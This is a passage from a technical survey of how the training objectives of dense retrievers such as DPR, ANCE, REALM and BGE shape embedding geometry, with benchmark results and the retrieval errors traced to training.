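Joint training also depends on the exact target. In one variant, Sachan and colleagues dropped the retrieval probability from Bayes' rule, making the target proportional to the reader's probabilities alone. The Alabama passages would then have targets of 0.62, 0.34 and 0.03, and the pushes would be +0.22, +0.14 and −0.37. This gives a bigger push to a helpful passage that ranks low, but also to an accidental match such as B.

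On the development sets, the variant scored 49.9% on Natural Questions and 69.6% on TriviaQA, slightly below EMDR²'s 50.4% and 71.1%. On WebQuestions, its training diverged and it scored 28.8%, compared with 49.9% for EMDR². Sachan and colleagues left the cause for later work.

They also tried an objective that they expected to fail, because it is highest when all the retrieved passages have the same probability. It would push B up by 0.4 and A and C down by 0.2 each. Exact match on Natural Questions fell to 14.1%, below the 26.0% that the same type of reader scored with no passages, so bad retrieval during training can apparently make a system less accurate than one with no retrieval.

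### Joint training since 2022

The variant that relies on the reader's probabilities alone failed on WebQuestions, but Izacard and colleagues later used the same kind of target in Atlas (2022), where they call it perplexity distillation. Atlas also starts from a contrastively trained retriever, which had learned to match random crops of the same document.

The 2025 and 2026 projects described earlier reported small gains. Cao and colleagues' second retriever, which approximates the target in Bayes' rule, beat a simpler form of joint training by about half a point. Liu, Liang and colleagues' reward-based training added 0.7 points.

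Both projects mainly kept the passage encoder fixed, as Karpukhin and colleagues had done, which may be another reason for the small gains besides the strong starting point. EMDR², which updated both encoders and rebuilt the index throughout training, raised DPR's top-50 accuracy by four points.

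## How the losses shape the embedding space

The losses of all five retrievers depend only on the scores of question-passage pairs. Many arrangements of vectors give the same scores, but each loss makes some arrangements more likely than others. The arrangement affects which passages the retriever returns too often and how many different sets of results it can return.

### Alignment and uniformity

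Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the effect of the contrastive loss with two quantities. They consider encoders that scale every vector to length 1, so that all vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. Alignment measures how close the two members of a matched pair lie:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{pairs}}\;\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha},\qquad\alpha>0$$

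Here f is the encoder and 𝔼 is an average. For α = 2, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so bringing a pair closer together is the same as raising its cosine. Uniformity measures how evenly the vectors spread over the sphere, using two texts x and y drawn independently:

$$L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2},\qquad t>0$$

Lower values are better for both. With t = 2, four vectors on a circle, each 10 degrees from the next, have a uniformity of −0.19, averaged over all pairs. Spacing them evenly around the circle gives −4.40. If two of them share one point and the other two share the opposite point, the average dot product is the same as with even spacing, but uniformity is only −1.10 because the exponential penalises vectors that nearly coincide.

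The contrastive loss produces both properties when there are many negatives. With M random negatives, the sum in its denominator is roughly M times an average term, and the positive's own term becomes negligible. Subtracting log M, which doesn't depend on the encoder, leaves

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

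The first term is lowest when both members of each pair have the same vector, and the second is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of negatives. At that rate, the error would be about 12 times smaller with BGE's 19,199 negatives than with DPR's 127 in-batch negatives.

The proof assumes one shared encoder, vectors of length 1, randomly drawn negatives and pairs whose members are interchangeable. BGE's training on web pairs comes closest to meeting these assumptions, although a title and its article are not interchangeable. DPR has two encoders and vectors of any length, and ANCE picks its negatives from the top of the ranking. The theorem doesn't cover these two models, so it is only a guide to what to expect from them.

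### What the marginal likelihood loss leaves open

The loss used by ORQA and REALM pushes a retrieved passage's score up or down in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability. Passages outside the retrieved candidates do not appear in the loss, so it does not push their scores directly.

The loss does not require a uniform spread, even among the candidates. If all passages had the same vector and were equally helpful to the reader, each passage's target would equal its current probability, so every push would be zero and the passages would stay together. With 128 identical passage vectors, DPR's loss would instead push the positive's score up by 0.99 and each of the others down by 0.008.

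REALM's loss can have an advantage when two passages state the same fact. It lets them stay close together, while a contrastive loss may wrongly treat one of them as a negative.

Each question's loss involves only its candidate passages, but this restriction may matter less over a whole training run. REALM's pretraining covered about 102 million sentences with seven retrieved passages each, an average of 55 retrievals for each of the 13 million passages, though some passages would have been retrieved far less often. DPR used at most 58,880 positives and as many BM25 negatives, together less than 0.6% of its collection. So contrastive training directly pushes only a small sample of passages towards an even spread, and the positions of the rest depend on how the encoder generalises from that sample.

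### Long vectors

When passages are scored by dot product, one can rank higher just because its vector is longer. The length of the question vector doesn't affect the ranking, because it scales every passage's score equally.

With dot-product scoring, a passage vector's length does the most harm to ranking when the question vectors point in similar directions. Suppose three question vectors of length 1 are spaced 20 degrees apart, and the correct passage for each has the same vector as the question. Each correct passage then scores 1. A fourth passage points the same way as the middle question but has length 1.2. It scores 1.2 for the middle question and 1.13 for the outer two, so it ranks first for all three. Under cosine similarity, it scores only 0.94 for the outer two and ranks below their correct passages. If the questions were 90 degrees apart, it would score 0 for the outer two even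 with the dot product.

A vector's length can also carry useful information. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained the same encoders on the same MS MARCO data and changed only which vectors they scaled to length 1. The table gives average nDCG on BEIR. Contriever is the retriever Izacard and colleagues trained on random crops, and RetroMAE is the kind of encoder BGE starts from.

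| Scaled to length 1 | Contriever | RetroMAE | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and passage (cosine) | 41.0 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| Question only | 44.0 | 41.1 | 21.1 |
| Passage only | 42.5 | 41.2 | 45.3 |
| Neither (dot product) | 43.5 | 40.1 | 13.4 |

Normalizing only the passage vectors gives better results than cosine in all three columns, although both methods rank passages by angle alone. The difference comes from training, where a longer question vector acts like a lower temperature for that question, so the encoder can learn how sharply to separate the passages for each question.

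The length of passage vectors helps during the search itself. Contriever trained with only the question vector scaled averaged 33.4 when the search used passage lengths and 27.3 when it ignored them. When Feng and Watanabe gave each retriever's passages to the same reader, exact match on TriviaQA was 40.2% with only the question scaled and 32.3% with cosine.

The Qwen3 model, which had no earlier retrieval training, did not learn useful lengths for its passage vectors even from 503,000 examples. So neither DPR's dot product nor BGE's cosine is right for every encoder. Feng and Watanabe used a temperature of 0.05, which suited cosine best, and their ranking of the methods held at three other temperatures. They did not report results for DPR's temperature of 1 or BGE's 0.01.

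### Separate clouds for questions and passages

ORQA, REALM and DPR encode questions and passages with separate networks, so the two kinds of vectors can form separate clouds. The dot product puts little constraint on where the clouds lie. Adding the same vector c to every passage gives

$$q\cdot(p+c)=q\cdot p+q\cdot c$$

Adding the same vector to every passage embedding adds the same term to all of a question's scores. That term cancels in the softmax, so the shift changes neither the loss nor the ranking. Stretching the passage embeddings in one direction and shrinking the question embeddings in that direction by the same factor also leaves every dot product unchanged. For these three systems, the distance between the question and passage embeddings and the average cosine between passages are therefore poor guides to retrieval quality.

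Cosine similarity removes the freedom to add the same vector c to every passage embedding without changing the loss, because this shift changes the angles between questions and passages. A shared encoder largely removes it too, because the same shift also moves the questions and adds a term c·p to the scores that differs between passages.

A retriever that uses the same encoder for questions and passages can still place them in different regions of the embedding space, because they are different kinds of text. *More Robust Dense Retrieval with Contrastive Dual Learning* (2021) measured this for ANCE, which has one encoder. The paper's method, DANCE, adds a second loss that trains the retriever to find the right question for each document. On MS MARCO, this spread the document embeddings further apart and moved the question embeddings closer to them.

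### Narrow cones and hubs

Anisotropy means vectors point in some directions much more than in others, often crowding into a narrow cone. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) describes this in BERT, the model from which DPR's training starts, and warns that it can make similarity scores misleading. The uniformity term should counteract this crowding, at least with random negatives.

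*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) measured the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension for 19 encoders. If all dimensions of a 768-number vector varied equally, each would have a share of 0.13%. Nine encoders exceeded 1%, the threshold for counting as crowded. Most contrastively trained encoders fell below 1%, and most ordinary language models were above it. Exceptions include E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model that is well spread.

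This pattern fits the theory, but the encoders also differ in size, data and architecture. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) adds that nobody has established a causal link between evenly spread embeddings and performance.

Crowding can produce hubs, which are passages that rank among the nearest for unusually many questions. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that a vector near the centre of the data is closer than most to all the others. Scaling vectors to length 1 stops a passage from becoming a hub because of its length, but a passage in the middle of a cone of questions still has a high cosine with all of them. An attacker can aim to put a passage in the middle of such a cone.

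*HypRAG* (2026) counted how often each of 100,000 MS MARCO passages appeared in the top ten for 6,980 questions. With one of its own encoders, 97.45% of the passages never appeared, so about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places. Even random retrieval would leave out about half the passages, but the skewness of its counts would be about 1.2, compared with 141 for this encoder. The encoder uses hyperbolic (curved) geometry, so its figures don't carry over to the five retrievers.

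In-batch negatives work against hubs because when a passage scores highly for many questions in the batch, each of them pushes its score down. ANCE should also use hubs as negatives often. A passage in the top 200 for 10,000 training questions would be drawn as a negative for about 50 of them in each pass through the data. REALM lowers a hub's score only when other candidates help the reader more.

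A correction after training is also possible. If μ is the average question vector, subtracting it from each question changes the score to

$$(q-\mu)\cdot p=q\cdot p-\mu\cdot p$$

Subtracting the average question vector from every question lowers the score of any passage that lies close to the average question, as a hub does. Subtracting the average passage vector from every passage would not change the rankings under the dot product, because it shifts all passage scores for a given question by the same amount.

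### Low temperature and near neighbours

A low temperature concentrates training on the closest negatives, which pushes near neighbours apart. It also lets the loss fall close to zero when the positive's cosine is only slightly higher than the negatives'. Suppose the 19,199 negatives in a BGE batch all have the same cosine. To lower the loss to 0.01, the positive's cosine must exceed theirs by 0.72 at a temperature of 0.05, but by only 0.14 at BGE's temperature of 0.01. A positive at 0.90 and unrelated texts at 0.75 would be enough for BGE, so training would do little to spread the vectors further.

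The first BGE models seem to be crowded in this way. According to their Hugging Face page, cosine similarities typically fall between 0.6 and 1 because the models were trained with a temperature of 0.01. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore exclude almost nothing. Rankings can still be good, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

The BGE range and the ANCE distances come from measuring the retrievers themselves or close variants. Much of the rest follows from the design or is inferred from it, as the table shows.

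| | Follows from the loss or design | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| ORQA | Training on questions cannot move the passages | The passages keep whatever spread ICT gave them |
| REALM | Only candidates get a direct push | Rarely retrieved passages may stay crowded |
| DPR | A passage's length can change its rank | Random in-batch negatives reduce hubs, mainly among passages like those in training |
| ANCE | Negatives come from near the question | Training separates neighbours more than it evens out the whole space |
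| BGE | Length cannot change a rank, and small cosine gaps satisfy the loss | Large batches make the spread more even, while the low temperature limits this |

### How many sets of results fit in a fixed dimension

The arrangement of the passage vectors limits which groups of passages a question vector can rank highest. If four passages A, B, C and D are spaced evenly around a circle, in that order, the two nearest to any question vector are neighbours. The retriever can return A and B as its top two but never A and C, so only four of the six possible pairs are available. In three dimensions, the passages can form a tetrahedron, which makes all six pairs possible.

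Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a general limit. They require that for every set of k passages out of n, some question scores all k at least 2γ above the rest. All vectors have length 1. For any two different sets, some passage i belongs only to the first and some passage j only to the second. The first set's question scores i at least 2γ above j, and the second set's question scores j at least 2γ above i. Since two passage vectors are at most 2 apart, the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart.

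Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one. The number of sets can't exceed that ratio, so

$$\binom nk\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^{d},\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom nk}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

Weller and colleagues calculate that, with 10 million passages and a required gap of 0.2, embeddings need at least 14 dimensions for pairs, 61 for sets of 10 and 521 for sets of 100.

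The last figure is misleading because no number of dimensions would be enough. Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that in a large collection, the gap can't exceed about 1/√k if every set of size k must be retrievable. For sets of 100, the limit is about 0.1, half the 0.2 that the calculation requires. A gap of 0.2 is possible only for sets of up to about 25.

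If no minimum gap between scores is required, about 2k dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge. But the gaps may then be so small that storing the vectors at ordinary precision would lose them. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a gap close to the largest possible. For a fixed k, the required dimension therefore grows only with the logarithm of the collection size, which helps explain how DPR can search 21 million passages using 768 numbers for each.

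Training may need more dimensions than the theoretical minimum. Weller and colleagues tried to make every pair of passages retrievable by adjusting the vectors directly, without an encoder, using the correct answers and the contrastive loss. This worked for up to 36 passages in 10 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A curve fitted to these results suggests a limit of 1.7 million passages for 768 dimensions, though this extrapolates far beyond the data.

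The loss partly causes these limits. In a similar test, Bangachev and colleagues compared the contrastive loss with a sigmoid loss, which is computed on each question-passage pair separately instead of using a softmax. The sigmoid loss succeeded with far fewer dimensions. Weller and colleagues note that developers of text retrievers rarely use the sigmoid loss because it has performed worse in practice.

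### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles that each list things a person likes. Its 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes apples?", and exactly two profiles correctly answer each one. These answers all come from the same 46 profiles, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

The table gives recall at 100, the share of the right profiles that a model ranks in its top 100. The first six are single-vector models.

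| Model | Numbers per vector | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed L 2.0 | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per word piece | 54.8% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6% |

Keeping only the first 128 dimensions of Gemini's embeddings lowered its recall from 10.0% to 0.3%, which Weller and colleagues take as evidence that dimension is a limiting factor. But recall ranges from 4.8% to 18.9% among models with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so dimension can't be the only cause.

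Reducing the collection to the 46 right profiles made the test easier, but Promptriever, the best single-vector model, still found only 54.3% of them in its top two results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 profiles in its prompt. BM25's success depends on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the things people liked with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3.

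### Whether dimension is the obstacle

In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT in theory, because each question has only two right profiles. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly.

S and colleagues attribute the models' low recall on LIMIT to unfamiliar data and a mismatch between how the models measure similarity and how the test defines relevance. After they fine-tuned single-vector models on part of LIMIT, recall at 10 on the held-out part rose from about 1% to 40%, but the models lost more than 40% of their recall on MS MARCO. Weller and colleagues reached only 2.8% when they fine-tuned a model on similar questions about people's likes, but with different items. The contrast suggests that the models can learn the particular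 items more easily than the general task.

S and colleagues also describe a problem they call drowning. A LIMIT profile lists 48 unrelated things, so each contributes only a small part of the single vector. In a collection of 50,000, some irrelevant profiles will score higher than relevant ones by chance. In their simplified model with d dimensions and ℓ items per profile, the chance that a random wrong profile outscores the right one falls like e^(−cd/ℓ) for some constant c. With a separate vector for each item, it falls much faster, like e^(−cd/log ℓ).

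In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested the role of dimension on 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with the 768-dimensional vectors of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Trained question encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%.

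The 95% is a loose upper bound, because choosing 768 numbers separately for each question is much easier than learning one rule for all questions. Still, it shows that the document vectors seldom caused low recall. On BRIGHT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model found 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning method may account for part of the gap.

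They also construct a task in which the right documents depend on whether a question contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small neural network could encode every question perfectly, but no training method that relies only on averages over the data can learn the task in a reasonable time. Real searches don't follow such a rule, so the proof shows only that good question vectors can exist and still be very hard to learn.

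For other tasks, dimension is an obstacle. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct questions and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above the irrelevant ones, while several vectors per text need only a moderate total size. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning improved single-vector models only marginally but multi-vector models substantially.

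## Retrieval errors that trace back to training

DPR searches Wikipedia well, but the same encoders do worse than word matching on medical papers, tweets and questions about obscure people. Errors like these depend heavily on the encoders' training data. Researchers have tested this link for some errors by retraining a model with one thing changed, but for others they have only compared finished models and suggested a cause.

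### New subject areas

*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested existing retrievers, without further training, on 18 datasets covering nine tasks, such as answering biomedical questions, checking claims and finding tweets about a news story. Measured by nDCG over the top ten results, DPR scored on average 47.7% below BM25, and ANCE 7.4% below. DPR beat BM25 on only one dataset, Natural Questions, which was part of its training data. ANCE, trained on MS MARCO, beat BM25 on four. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, ANCE scored 0.306 and BM25 scored 0.465.

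The tests account for part of this gap. Annotators usually judge only the texts that earlier systems found, often by word matching, and any other text counts as irrelevant. In TREC-COVID, a set of questions about coronavirus research, annotators had not judged 14.4% of ANCE's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. After Thakur and colleagues judged these results, ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668.

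These results also don't isolate a cause, since DPR and ANCE differ in training data, negatives and starting model. They show that a good score on the training dataset doesn't reliably predict good retrieval on other subjects.

Newer models have overtaken BM25. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 retrievers under the same conditions on BEIR's 14 public datasets and on LoTTE, which comes from StackExchange forums. The LoTTE score is the share of questions with a relevant text in the top five results.

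| Retriever | BEIR, nDCG | LoTTE |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.251 | 27.9% |
| ANCE | 0.399 | 56.7% |
| BM25 | 0.427 | 47.7% |
| BGE large v1.5 | 0.528 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.529 | 68.9% |
| NV-Embed-v2, 7 billion parameters | 0.612 | 87.6% |

More varied training data is a likely reason for the improvement, but the newer models also differ in size and starting point. BEIR is also a weaker test of new subjects than it was in 2021, because developers can train on the questions supplied with several of its datasets. Velev and Spitz included only models with more than 100 citations, so the newest ones are missing. BM25 can still outperform dense retrievers where training data is scarce, as it did against the 1-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 on specialist Greek texts.

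### Reranking, hybrid search and synthetic questions

Reranking was the most reliable remedy in the original BEIR tests. A small cross-encoder that reordered BM25's top 100 results scored 11% above BM25 on average and beat it on 16 of the 18 datasets. With a million documents, this took 450 milliseconds per question on a GPU, compared with about 20 milliseconds for a dense retriever. Large language models now rerank much better. In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), the 26-billion-parameter Gemma-4 reordered BM25's top 100 on seven BEIR datasets and raised average nDCG from 0.398 to 0.548, without training for the task.

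Hybrid search combines a dense retriever with BM25. Their scores are on different scales, so many systems combine the ranks instead, using reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{score}(p)=\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{dense}}(p)}+\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}(p)}$$

With the constant set to 60, a common choice, a passage that ranks tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or 0.029. One that ranks first in the dense list and hundredth in the BM25 list scores 0.023. The formula therefore favours passages that both methods rank fairly high, which helps when the two methods are about equally good and can hurt when one is much better.

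*CeQe* (2026) combined BM25 with a dense encoder of only 30 million parameters, and the hybrid did not lose recall in the top 100 on any of seven BEIR datasets. On Natural Questions, recall rose from 0.75 to 0.92, apparently measured against BM25 alone. But in *MuninAI* (2026), which searched 64,183 scientific papers, BM25 alone scored 0.378 and a BGE encoder alone scored 0.485. Fusing them gave 0.490, not a significant gain over BGE alone.

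A third remedy is to train on synthetic questions about the new collection. For each BEIR dataset, Thakur and colleagues had a language model write five questions per document, for up to 100,000 documents, and trained a separate copy of a dense retriever called TAS-B on them. The retriever's score rose from 0.481 to 0.619 on TREC-COVID and from 0.314 to 0.347 on StackExchange questions, but fell from 0.463 to 0.358 on Natural Questions. Averaged over all the datasets, the retriever did slightly worse relative to BM25 after the extra training. The method seems to help mainly on specialised collections, where the original training data is least useful.

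### Rare names

Dense retrievers can fail on very simple questions that contain a rare name. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built a test called EntityQuestions by turning 24 kinds of fact from the database Wikidata into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". DPR trained on Natural Questions had a top-20 accuracy of 49.7%, compared with 72.0% for BM25. On questions about whom someone married, DPR scored 35.6% and BM25 scored 89.7%. REALM also scored well below BM25, so pretraining on hidden names does not solve the problem.

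DPR did well on the most common names but got worse quickly as names became rarer. BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was. DPR also did better on names from its training questions than on randomly chosen names.

To test whether retraining would help, Sciavolino and colleagues then fine-tuned DPR on up to 8,000 facts of one kind, which shared no words with the test facts. Top-20 accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. It rose just as much when the training questions were worded differently ("What is the birthplace of...?"). DPR can therefore handle names it has never seen, provided it has learned what this kind of question asks for.

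Most of the improvement on birthplace questions came from training the passage encoder. Training only that encoder raised accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for training only the question encoder. Before fine-tuning, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions were close together, so they were hard to separate by moving the question's vector. ORQA has the same weakness because its passage encoder is fixed.

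After fine-tuning on birthplace questions, however, average accuracy across all 24 kinds of fact was still only 56.2%, and accuracy on Natural Questions had fallen from 80.1% to 62.8%. Training on a mix of the two kinds of questions kept accuracy on Natural Questions higher, at 70.8%, but accuracy on birthplace questions was only 52.0%.

Rare names remain difficult for much stronger encoders. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several on PopQA, another set of questions built from Wikidata, and grouped the questions by how common their subjects are. The table gives top-10 accuracy.

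| Retriever | Rarest names | Most common names |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| BGE | 53.9% | 82.4% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever with random synthetic questions | 66.8% | 82.7% |
| Contriever with selected synthetic questions (RPDR) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

BGE and NV-Embed do far better than BM25 on common names but clearly worse on rare ones. The gap is smaller on the rarest names in EntityQuestions, where BM25 found an answer in its top ten results for 48.3% of the questions and two dense models scored very slightly higher, although the paper's text says BM25 beat all the dense models.

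RPDR generates questions about rare subjects from Wikidata and trains Contriever on about 22,000 of them. It keeps only questions that a second model can reconstruct from their embeddings, on the theory that a retriever learns these more easily. Training on the synthetic questions without this selection adds 14.5 points on rare names, and the selection adds another 7.7. The synthetic questions follow templates similar to PopQA's, so much of the gain may come from learning the kind of question, as in the birthplace experiment. Zhang and colleagues still found names that BM25 handled better, and sending questions about those names to BM25 improved the results further.

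### Short passages, early mentions and matching words

A retriever can also rank a passage higher for reasons unrelated to whether it answers the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, examined this using pairs of texts that differed in one respect, with 250 questions per test. They tested models including Contriever, a RetroMAE encoder and Dragon+, a dual encoder related to DPR.

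The retrievers gave higher scores to a single sentence containing the answer than to the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They also scored texts higher when the answer came at the beginning, when the text repeated the name in the question, and when it spelled that name as the question did. For "When was Seyhun born?", for example, a biography that used the name "Seyhun" scored higher than the same biography with "Houshang Seyhoun". The paper reports these differences mostly as t-statistics, which show that they are consistent but not how far they would move a passage in a real ranking.

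Combined, these preferences usually outweighed the presence of the answer. One text repeated the subject's name and then gave a sentence about the subject that didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Contriever and RetroMAE scored the text with the answer higher in 0.4% of the pairs, and the best model, the 8-billion-parameter ReasonIR, did so in 8.0%. Few real passages are as jumbled as the second text, so the test shows a weakness under extreme conditions rather than a typical error rate.

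The retriever's choice of passage strongly affects the language model's accuracy. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the passage containing the answer. With the passage the retrievers preferred, it was about as accurate as with no passage. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the preferred passage, accuracy fell 34% below the no-passage level.

One experiment links the preference for short texts to training. Thakur and colleagues trained two copies of DistilBERT on MS MARCO with the same contrastive loss and changed only the similarity measure. The copy trained with cosine similarity retrieved shorter documents on every dataset they examined. In TREC-COVID, about 42,000 of the 171,000 documents have a title but no abstract, and the cosine copy often returned these. The dot-product copy mostly returned papers with abstracts and scored 15.3 points higher.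 A model trained with the dot product can give long documents longer vectors and so higher scores. However, cosine scored higher on most of the other datasets, so switching to the dot product is not a general solution. Removing the title-only records would probably be a better fix for TREC-COVID.

The evidence on position is less direct. Fayyaz and colleagues cite 2024 work in which the bias toward early text appeared during contrastive pretraining and grew stronger during fine-tuning on MS MARCO. They suggest causes for the other biases but don't test them. They think unrelated sentences dilute the single vector that must represent the whole text. They also note that Contriever, before any training on labelled questions, tended to score texts without the answer higher than texts with it. Its training pairs are random crops of the same document, so training rewards a shared topic whether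 or not one crop answers a question.

### Negation and contradiction

*NevIR* (2023) tests whether retrievers can tell apart two passages that differ by a negation. "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked," for example, share a topic and nearly all their words. Each test item has two such passages and two questions, one for each passage. The retriever gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random ranking succeeds 25% of the time.

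A retriever that ignores negation does worse than that. With a dual encoder, question vectors q₁ and q₂ and passage vectors p₁ and p₂, success requires

$$q_1\cdot(p_1-p_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\cdot(p_1-p_2)<0$$

If the two questions have almost the same vector, both products usually have the same sign. The retriever then ranks the same passage higher both times and gets no credit.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models.

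| Model | Type | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | Dual encoder | 6.5% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | Dual encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM, 7 billion parameters | Dual encoder | 39.0% |
| BGE reranker v2-m3 | Cross-encoder | 43.5% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | Language model ranking both passages | 77.3% |

Reranking helps with negation because the reranker can compare "not" in the question with "not" in the passage. How much it helps depends heavily on the reranker.

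The training data may explain the low scores of dual encoders. Random in-batch negatives are usually about another topic, and BM25 negatives are seldom the right passage with its meaning reversed by one word. The contrastive loss can therefore get close to zero without the encoder learning how "not" changes a passage's meaning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) mentions the scarcity of negation in pretraining data as another possible cause, but notes that large language models have similar trouble despite their enormous training sets.

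Fine-tuning on NevIR's training questions raised one dual encoder's NevIR score from 11.1% to 50.1%, but left it with an MRR@10 of only 0.06 on a sample of MS MARCO. Choosing the training checkpoint by the average of both scores kept NevIR at 48.9% and MS MARCO at 0.20. The improvement did not carry over to questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that only a cross-encoder improved on both kinds of question after training on one. The dual encoder may have learned the patterns of one dataset more than the meaning of negation.

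Current embedding models still have difficulty with contradictions. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each document, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. A model with no preference would score the original higher in 50% of pairs. For the smallest edits, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model did so in 58.1% of pairs and Jina AI's small v5 model in 56.3%, compared with 83.9% for BM25.

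Abrishamchian and colleagues count this as a success for BM25, but it is a limited one. The search topics don't specify which version of a claim is true, so BM25 is probably responding to changes in wording. The dense scores are more worrying because their median difference is about 0.01, so either version, or both, could end up in the language model's prompt.

### Outdated facts

The same problem arises when a fact has two versions and only one is still true. *StaleBench* (2026) tests this in an AI agent's memory. A question such as "Where does Anna work?" names the person but not the employer, so every stored note about Anna's job matches it about equally well. Cosine similarity ranked the current version first for 46.4% of facts, close to what random choice among the stored versions would give.

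Sorting the matching notes by date raised this by 46 points, to about 92%. But one of the two language models that read the results answered worse than with no fix, perhaps because the older notes were still in its prompt. Deleting old versions is also risky. One method replaced a note whenever a new one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with it. Of its 482 replacements, 73 overwrote a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the memory altogether.

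Adding the date to the question doesn't necessarily help. In *TimelyRAG* (2026), where documents overlap and change over time, it lowered BGE-M3's retrieval score from 0.178 to 0.135. Filtering by the correct dates raised BM25's score from 0.209 to 0.332, but a real system would first have to work out those dates. Retrieval errors matter because language models tend to rely on the texts they are given. In *HoH* (2025), a test with 96,124 questions, outdated texts often led them to give confident wrong answers.

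Pretraining may add a preference for older facts. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared passages that were identical except for the answer they named, and used each retriever's word-prediction layer to measure how strongly the model predicted the usual answer. In all eight retrievers, including DPR, E5 and Qwen3, the more strongly the model predicted that answer, the higher it tended to score the passage containing it. The correlation was 0.21 for DPR and 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. It was weaker but still positive when the passage with the predicted answer was about a different relation from the one in the question.

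These are correlations, and Avigad and colleagues did not retrain a model with different knowledge. The researchers suggest that the bias could cause outdated answers to be retrieved when facts change, but they didn't test this. If they are right, encoders built on more knowledgeable language models may need date filters more than older encoders do.

### Scores without an absolute meaning

A retriever always returns its top k passages, even if the collection contains nothing relevant. Rejecting passages below a fixed score may not solve this, because the contrastive loss doesn't make scores comparable across questions. Adding the same number to all of a question's scores leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

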